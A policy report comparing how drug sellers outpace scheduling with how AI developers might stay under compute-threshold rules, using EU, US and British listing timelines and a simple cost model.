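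No major rule currently controls AI models by listing them. The United States briefly controlled exports of two models by name, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but their weights were private, so outsiders could not publish altered copies. Two House committee chairmen have urged a ban on Chinese models in US federal systems. Such a ban would have to define whether the coding model that Anysphere built on a Moonshot model is Chinese, and how much further training would make it American.

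California nearly adopted a class-wide description for such cases in Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill would have covered "derivatives" of a listed model, including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. More fine-tuning than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. A slight change would therefore not have taken a model outside the law, but an open-weight developer would have been partly responsible for versions it had never seen. The Commission's guidelines reflect the same problem. They place duties on those who make large changes on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the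 effects of smaller ones.

### Dividing one training effort

Under the EU guidelines, a developer can't avoid the 10^25 FLOP threshold by training in stages or sharing the work with other companies if the work ends up in the same weights. If three partners each train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then merge the weights, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who starts from existing weights has to include the compute that produced them. If one company builds a model on behalf of another, the company that puts it on the market is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

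The count also includes private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines leave out several other things:

- the compute behind synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text
- experiments that only taught the staff something
- auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers during training
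- the training of the parent model in distillation

Each exclusion has a practical reason, but a developer's total spending on compute can be far higher than the figure that counts.

Moving the work to a subsidiary does not help in California either, because the revenue test includes affiliates. But an independent partner is not an affiliate, so two unrelated companies could each stay below the revenue limit.

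Some methods reduce total compute instead of hiding part of it. In model expansion, a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch could take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines count both stages, but the sum can still fall below the threshold. A regulator could hardly call this evasion, because a developer would want the saving anyway.

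### Several models in one product

Many products already use more than one model. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model. OpenAI presented this as a way to give quick answers without losing quality, and nothing suggests that compute thresholds influenced the design.

The EU counts compute for each model separately. If a product uses five models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, their total is 3 × 10^25, but none of them passes the threshold. If the developer merged the five into one set of weights, the total would count, even if users could not see any difference.

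The Commission can designate a model by its capability, so it is unclear what it would designate if the capability came from the combination. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* lists the boundary between a model and a system among the Act's unsettled questions. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised certain AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, so it can examine the whole product, though the systemic-risk duties still apply to the models inside it. Research on combining models for misuse suggests that testing each model separately can miss what several can do together.

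### Tools and long computation at use time

A model can also become more capable after training by searching the web, running code or working on a problem for hours. The thresholds count only compute used to enhance a model before its release, so they exclude compute used in these ways. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that this approach could replace even more of the training compute, but each answer would take 100,000 to a million times the normal compute.

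This takes a lot of compute for a popular product. Suppose a normal answer takes 2,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If each answer used 1,000 times that amount, the developer would use up the compute it saved on training after about 250 million answers. At 100 times, it would take 2.5 billion. A large chatbot gives that many answers quickly, so its owner would do better to train the bigger model. But somebody who needs only a few thousand very good answers would keep almost all of the savings, and a dangerous use may need no more than that.

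EU law can take some of this into account. The Act's criteria for designating a model include the tools it can use, and the guidelines advise providers who contest a classification to describe expected tool use. California's vetoed bill would have treated a listed model combined with other software as a derivative, so adding tools would not have taken it off the list.

### Would evasion be worth the trouble?

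Fine-tuners have little reason to evade the one-third rule. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $17 million at the price DeepSeek reported for V3. Hardly anyone will reach that threshold by accident, and those who can afford it could usually afford the paperwork too.

Large developers have more duties to avoid, but complying with the systemic-risk duties probably costs them much less than releasing a worse product. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have to advertise what their models can do, and scores close to those of much larger models would attract attention. The Act's panel of scientific experts can then alert the Commission. Training on this scale also takes months of planning and leaves records of chip use, which the AI Office can demand.

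However, a workaround can be easy to see and still be legal. Nvidia sold the A800 openly until the government changed the rule. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, the heavier duties begin only when it informs the provider. The guidelines also accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

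## Which is cheaper, a new variant or a new listing?

A new drug variant is usually cheaper than a new listing. The seller can often order a compound that chemists described years ago, while a government has to collect evidence, consult experts and change the law. But a variant isn't worth launching if it costs too much to develop or if the government controls it too soon.

### When does a variant pay?

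Let m be the seller's monthly profit from a variant, T the number of months before a control takes effect, and c the cost of finding and launching the variant. It pays if

m × T > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that a variant costs $100,000 to launch and earns $50,000 a month. If regulators take 18 months to control it, the seller earns $900,000 and makes a profit of $800,000. If they take one month, he earns $50,000 and loses half of what he spent. He breaks even after c ÷ m, or two months.

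Emergency listing shortens T, a class-wide ban raises c, and action against producers lowers m, for example by forcing them to use slower and riskier routes. The table shows how each measure changes the example. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | m | T | c | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing | $50,000 | 18 | $100,000 | +$800,000 |
| Emergency listing in six months | $50,000 | 6 | $100,000 | +$200,000 |
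| Emergency listing in one month | $50,000 | 1 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Class-wide ban | $50,000 | 18 | $1,000,000 | −$100,000 |
| Action against producers | $5,000 | 18 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
| Milder forms of all three | $20,000 | 6 | $150,000 | −$30,000 |

Listing the drug in six months instead of 18 cuts the seller's profit by three quarters, but he still launches the variant. Each of the milder measures in the last row would leave him with a profit if the government used it alone.

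A more realistic model would allow for failure, because most new psychoactive substances never sell in quantity. If only one launch in ten succeeds, the seller in the first row spends $1,000,000 on ten launches to earn $900,000, so he needs a cheaper way to try out candidates.

The model also assumes that sales end when the control begins, but they often continue. The seller's gain from an unlisted drug is the extra profit over selling a listed one. If he could still earn $45,000 a month from the listed drug, the variant adds only $5,000 a month, or $90,000 over 18 months, and he would do better to keep selling the listed drug illegally. This may be why some European makers went back to a synthetic cannabinoid that was already controlled. Weak enforcement can therefore reduce the number of new drugs, so a fall in that number is not always a good sign.

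T can also differ between countries and customers. A seller who supplies ten countries loses only one market when one of them lists the drug. For buyers who want a drug that tests won't detect, T ends when laboratories update their tests, whether or not the drug has been listed.

Reuter and Pardo cite a real case that gives a rough value for T. The chair of the ACMD, Britain's drugs advisory council, told Parliament that the country had seen three rounds of synthetic cannabinoids in five years, with the second and third appearing in response to controls on the round before. That is about one round every 20 months, close to the 18 months in the example.

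### How long listing takes

The table gives the time from when a drug was first detected, or began to spread, until it was controlled. The formal procedure starts with EUDA's initial report in the EU, the WHO committee's meeting at the UN, the DEA's letter to the health department in the United States, and the ACMD's report in Britain.

| Drug and authority | First noticed | Control in force | Total time | Formal procedure |
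|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-BMC, EU | 2011 | January 2026 | over 14 years | 9 months |
| NEP, EU | March 2014 | January 2026 | 11 years 10 months | 9 months |
| 2-MMC, EU | March 2014 | January 2026 | 11 years 10 months | 9 months |
| Bromazolam, US | 2016 | March 2026 | almost 10 years | 21 months |
| HHC, UN | May 2022 | December 2025 | 43 months | 14 months |
| Seven nitazenes, US | 2023–24 | October 2025 | under 3 years | 6 months |
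| Seven orphines, Britain | spring 2025 | June 2026 | about 14 months | 6 weeks |

In every case, more time passed before the formal procedure than during it.

### Three cathinones in the EU

The totals for the EU overstate how long sellers had a profitable legal market. EUDA reports that authorities recorded 157 kg of 2-MMC powder in seizures and imports from 2013 to 2017, 39 grams from 2018 to 2021, and 45.7 tonnes from 2022 to 2024. Counting from 2022, the EU took about four years to control the drug.

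National laws also ended the legal trade earlier in many places. Sixteen member states already controlled 2-MMC under their drug laws, according to the European Commission's *Delegierte Richtlinie (EU) .../... der Kommission* (2025), the German text of the EU measure. The Netherlands, which reported 148 imports from India totalling 44.4 tonnes, or 97% of all the 2-MMC powder on record, banned the whole class in July 2025, six months before the EU control. The tonnages may include double counting, because police sometimes seize a shipment that customs has recorded as a legal import.

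The second wave of 2-MMC needed no new chemistry. EUDA explains that European suppliers began importing large quantities of cathinones from Indian chemical companies in 2019, and that drugs China had since controlled came back through this route. The "variant" therefore cost little more than finding another factory. Its unlisted status helped importers more than users, most of whom had not asked for 2-MMC. About 1,500 of the 1,902 samples that drug-checking services collected had been sold as 3-MMC, which the Netherlands had banned in 2021.

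The scientists worked quickly once the procedure began. EUDA submitted its initial reports on 4 April 2025, and its scientific committee assessed the risks on 20 and 21 May. The Commission then took until 14 October to adopt the control. According to EUDA, the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, the measure came into force on 12 January 2026, and member states had six more months to change their laws. The full procedure took 15 months where a country had no law of its own.

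Kiorri (2026), in *Synthetic opioids*, reports that EUDA received stronger powers in July 2024 and that its director, Lorraine Nolan, describes a faster path from detection to control. The cathinone case does not yet show faster work by the Commission. Almost five months passed between the risk assessment and the Commission's decision, compared with four months for 3-MMC under the older rules, from 18 November 2021 to 18 March 2022, according to EMCDDA's risk assessment report on that drug.

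The two orphines that EUDA began reviewing in spring 2026 will be a better test. If they take as long as the cathinones did, the EU will control them in early 2027, almost three years after they were first reported.

### The UN's yearly cycle

WHO's expert committee now meets each October, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes the following March. A drug that misses the October agenda normally waits another year. Even if laboratories first report an opioid in January and the committee takes it up that October, the vote comes 14 months after the report, and governments are officially notified about three months after the vote. A stimulant or cannabinoid listed under the 1971 convention can then be traded legally under the treaty for another 180 days.

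The committee can also review only a few substances at each meeting. By October 2025 the UN had not reviewed 2-MMC, NEP or 4-BMC, although 2-MMC and NEP had been on the European market for 12 years and 4-BMC for 14.

National governments then have to change their own laws, which can add months or years. The United States controlled two nitazenes on 15 August 2025, five months after the UN vote of 12 March, according to the Federal Register. For bromazolam, a sedative in the same family as Valium, two years passed between the UN vote and the American order.

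### Emergency listing in the United States

The DEA can put a drug in Schedule I for two years if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety, and can add a year if proceedings for a permanent listing have begun. It has to weigh only three of the eight factors that a permanent listing requires: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The agency writes to the health department, publishes a notice, and can issue the order 30 days later. In June 2026, DEA (2026) gave notice of a temporary control on O-desmethyltramadol, a relative of the painkiller tramadol, that could take effect on 24 July.

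The DEA can list drugs on little evidence, as it did with seven nitazenes. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025), forensic laboratories had reported finding the seven drugs 184 times since 2023, and 114 of those reports were for one compound. Another had been found four times, all in one state. The agency could act because laboratory tests showed that the drugs worked much like nitazenes already in Schedule I. It wrote to the health department on 15 April 2025, published its notice on 26 June and issued the order on 15 October. The order came 111 days after the notice, almost four times the minimum wait.

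The DEA does not have to use this power quickly. American police first found bromazolam in 2016, and laboratory reports rose sharply from 2021. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) records 16,614 finds by February 2026, in all 50 states. It also records 201 deaths among the 259 overdose cases in the agency's own testing programme, most of which also involved fentanyl. The DEA wrote to the health department in June 2024 and had an answer in two weeks. It asked for an updated answer a year later, published its notice in December 2025 and issued the order on 16 March 2026.

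Emergency orders have not stopped new variants from appearing. Between August 2020 and October 2025, the DEA used five of these orders to control 19 nitazenes. It used the same power against new synthetic cannabinoids in seven years between 2013 and 2021, according to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*. In the model's terms, T may have stayed above the break-even point, or sellers may have earned enough in other countries to make new variants profitable.

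### Emergency listing in Britain

Since November 2011, the home secretary has been able to control a drug for up to 12 months with immediate effect, provided that Parliament agrees within 40 sitting days, according to the *Temporary class drug factsheet*. The ACMD must support the order. It recommended controls on orphines on 30 April 2026, and a temporary order took effect 42 days later, according to the British government's *Circular 002/2026* (2026). People who make, import or supply the drugs face up to 14 years in prison, but possession for personal use is not an offence under the order.

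The Hansard debate *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026) covers the period before those 42 days. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs that orphines had emerged in force in spring 2025 and had been involved in at least 22 deaths, 14 of them between December and March. Selling orphines was already illegal during that time, since the ACMD considered that the 2016 ban on psychoactive substances applied to them. The temporary order, the first in a decade, brought heavier penalties and made orphine offences easier to prosecute.

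The order names seven orphines. The ACMD had also recommended two class descriptions, but advised leaving them out of the temporary order because the evidence was strongest for the seven. An opposition spokesman pointed out that an Australian drug-monitoring network had identified 14 orphines. Jones agreed that new opioids appear as the government acts on others, and promised to use a broader description in the permanent law.

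Writing that description takes more care than naming seven molecules. Janssen, which first developed these opioids, also made closely related medicines, including the antipsychotics benperidol and droperidol, and the ACMD wants a description that excludes them. Emergency listing therefore tends to shorten T without changing c much. A government can change both at once, as the United States did in 2018 with an emergency order against fentanyl variants as a class, but it needs to know the chemical family well.

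### What does each side pay?

There are no reliable public prices for developing an illicit variant, because manufacturers don't publish what they charge and sellers don't publish what they pay. The evidence for a low cost is indirect. Research papers and patents describe many of the candidates, and suppliers can revive an old drug, as they did with 2-MMC. Sellers also keep launching drugs that mostly fail, which they would be unlikely to do if each launch were very expensive.

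Governments do not publish a price per listing either, but the documents show the work involved. For its report on 2-MMC, EUDA sent questions to all 27 member states, Türkiye, Norway and six international or EU bodies, and all of them replied. It began collecting information on 28 February 2025 and had largely finished by 14 March. Two weeks of replies from laboratories and health ministries is not a great expense for 29 countries, but it was possible only because they already had laboratories, reporting systems and years of data.

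People can also be harmed while regulators wait for evidence. Before the EU acted on NEP, six member states had reported 63 deaths after confirmed exposure to it, though exposure does not prove that NEP caused each death. Regulators do not always need deaths before they act, since the EU controlled 4-BMC when no country had reported a death from it.

*How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* proposes listing a new drug provisionally, which would stop ordinary sales but let licensed laboratories study it. Experts would reclassify the drug when the results came in. This would shorten T without making the first decision final. It would also reduce a loss that the model ignores, the research that scientists give up when a listing makes a drug hard to obtain.

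Under a law proposed in New Zealand in 2012, a company could sell a new drug if it first showed, at its own expense, that the risk was low. Reuter and Pardo report that more than two years after the law passed, no product was legally on sale. The government had not defined "low risk", it restricted animal testing, and other tests cost too much for a market of 4.2 million people. For legal sellers, c had risen above any possible value of m × T, but the law did not change c for illegal sellers.

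### Drugs, chemical agents, chips and AI models

The same four questions apply to the other controlled items. The AI costs below are based on DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 and R1 models and cover only computing for the final training runs. At V3's price per operation, one pass through the 32 billion tokens in the earlier distillation example would cost about $34,000.

| | Drugs | Chemical agents | AI chips | AI models |
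|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a variant | Probably low, especially for a published or revived compound | Unknown, probably high | Low for slowing an existing chip, high for a new design | About $34,000 for a distillation pass, $294,000 for R1's further training, $5.6 million for V3's final run |
| Time to list | Six weeks after expert advice to more than 14 years after first detection | 20 months from proposal to control (2018–20) | 11 months for the A800, 17 for the H20 | No new law needed for the EU to designate a model, but its compute threshold has not changed |
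| Capable makers | Many | Few, mainly governments | A handful | Few for the largest models, thousands for altered copies |
| Proving what an item is | Exact, with a good laboratory and a reference sample | Exact, once a laboratory knows the agent | Easy, from published specifications | Compute is an estimate, and ability needs tests |

The $34,000 excludes the price of the teacher's answers. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, they would cost $320,000, nearly ten times as much as the training. The $294,000 also excludes the cost of V3, but a company could start from V3's public weights for free. The largest models of 2026 presumably cost far more than V3 did.

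The model works well for chips, although they are the least like drugs. Nvidia could earn a great deal in China each month, and slowing a chip it had already designed cost little by comparison. A commerce secretary threatened to control any redesigned chip the next day, which would have cut T to almost nothing, but the H20 stayed uncontrolled for 17 months.

This comparison works badly for chemical agents. A government that wants to poison an opponent is not trying to recover development costs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans using unlisted agents as weapons, so in legal terms T is zero.

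### Where the comparison between drugs and AI fails

The largest AI models are much harder to make than a cannabinoid. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips, a data centre, a great deal of electricity and scarce engineers. Only a few companies have all of these, and regulators know who they are. Under the EU's two-week notification rule, the Commission can also learn of a model months before anyone uses it. Drug regulators usually hear of a new product when customs officers seize it or a hospital treats somebody who took it. A government could therefore have its control on a frontier model ready before the first sale.

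This advantage is much smaller for fine-tuned and distilled models, a part of the AI market that is closer to the drug trade. These models have many makers, the compute is easy to rent, and the work looks like ordinary engineering.

The motive is also different. A drug schedule closes the legal market to a listed product, while the AI laws of the EU, California and New York mainly add duties. A developer who stays below a threshold saves the cost of complying but may have to sell a weaker model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that compliance would cost $500,000 a month and the weaker model would earn $2 million a month less. The developer would lose $1.5 million a month by staying below the threshold, however long the regulator takes to act. The incentive would be much stronger under a treaty that banned large training runs, because a developer above the threshold would lose the whole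 product.

A laboratory with good equipment can identify a molecule exactly. Not every European laboratory can tell 2-MMC from 3-MMC and mephedrone, and EUDA had to leave out reports that did not specify which of the three the laboratory had found. The DEA thinks bromazolam was probably underreported while laboratories were still obtaining reference samples. A better instrument or a reference sample solves these practical problems.

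Better instruments do not solve the problem for AI models. A regulator can identify an exact copy by comparing the files, but changing a single weight makes the files differ while leaving the model's behaviour practically the same. To show that two models are alike, the regulator has to test what they can do. A test can miss an ability that better instructions would bring out, and a developer can train a model to do well on known tests. Experts would probably dispute the similarity of two models in court, as they do with "substantially similar" molecules under the US analogue law, but with less agreement on how to measure it.

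Late listing is less useful for some AI models than for drugs. Somebody has to manufacture, ship and sell every dose of a drug, so cutting off the supply reduces use once stocks run down, as seems to have happened with synthetic cannabinoids in Britain after China's class-wide ban. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world can download them the same day and copy them at almost no cost. Regulators can later punish the developer and keep the model out of government offices, but people will still have their copies. Often nobody is selling the model, so there is no monthly profit for regulators to reduce.

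By contrast, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, faster than any government has removed a drug from the market.
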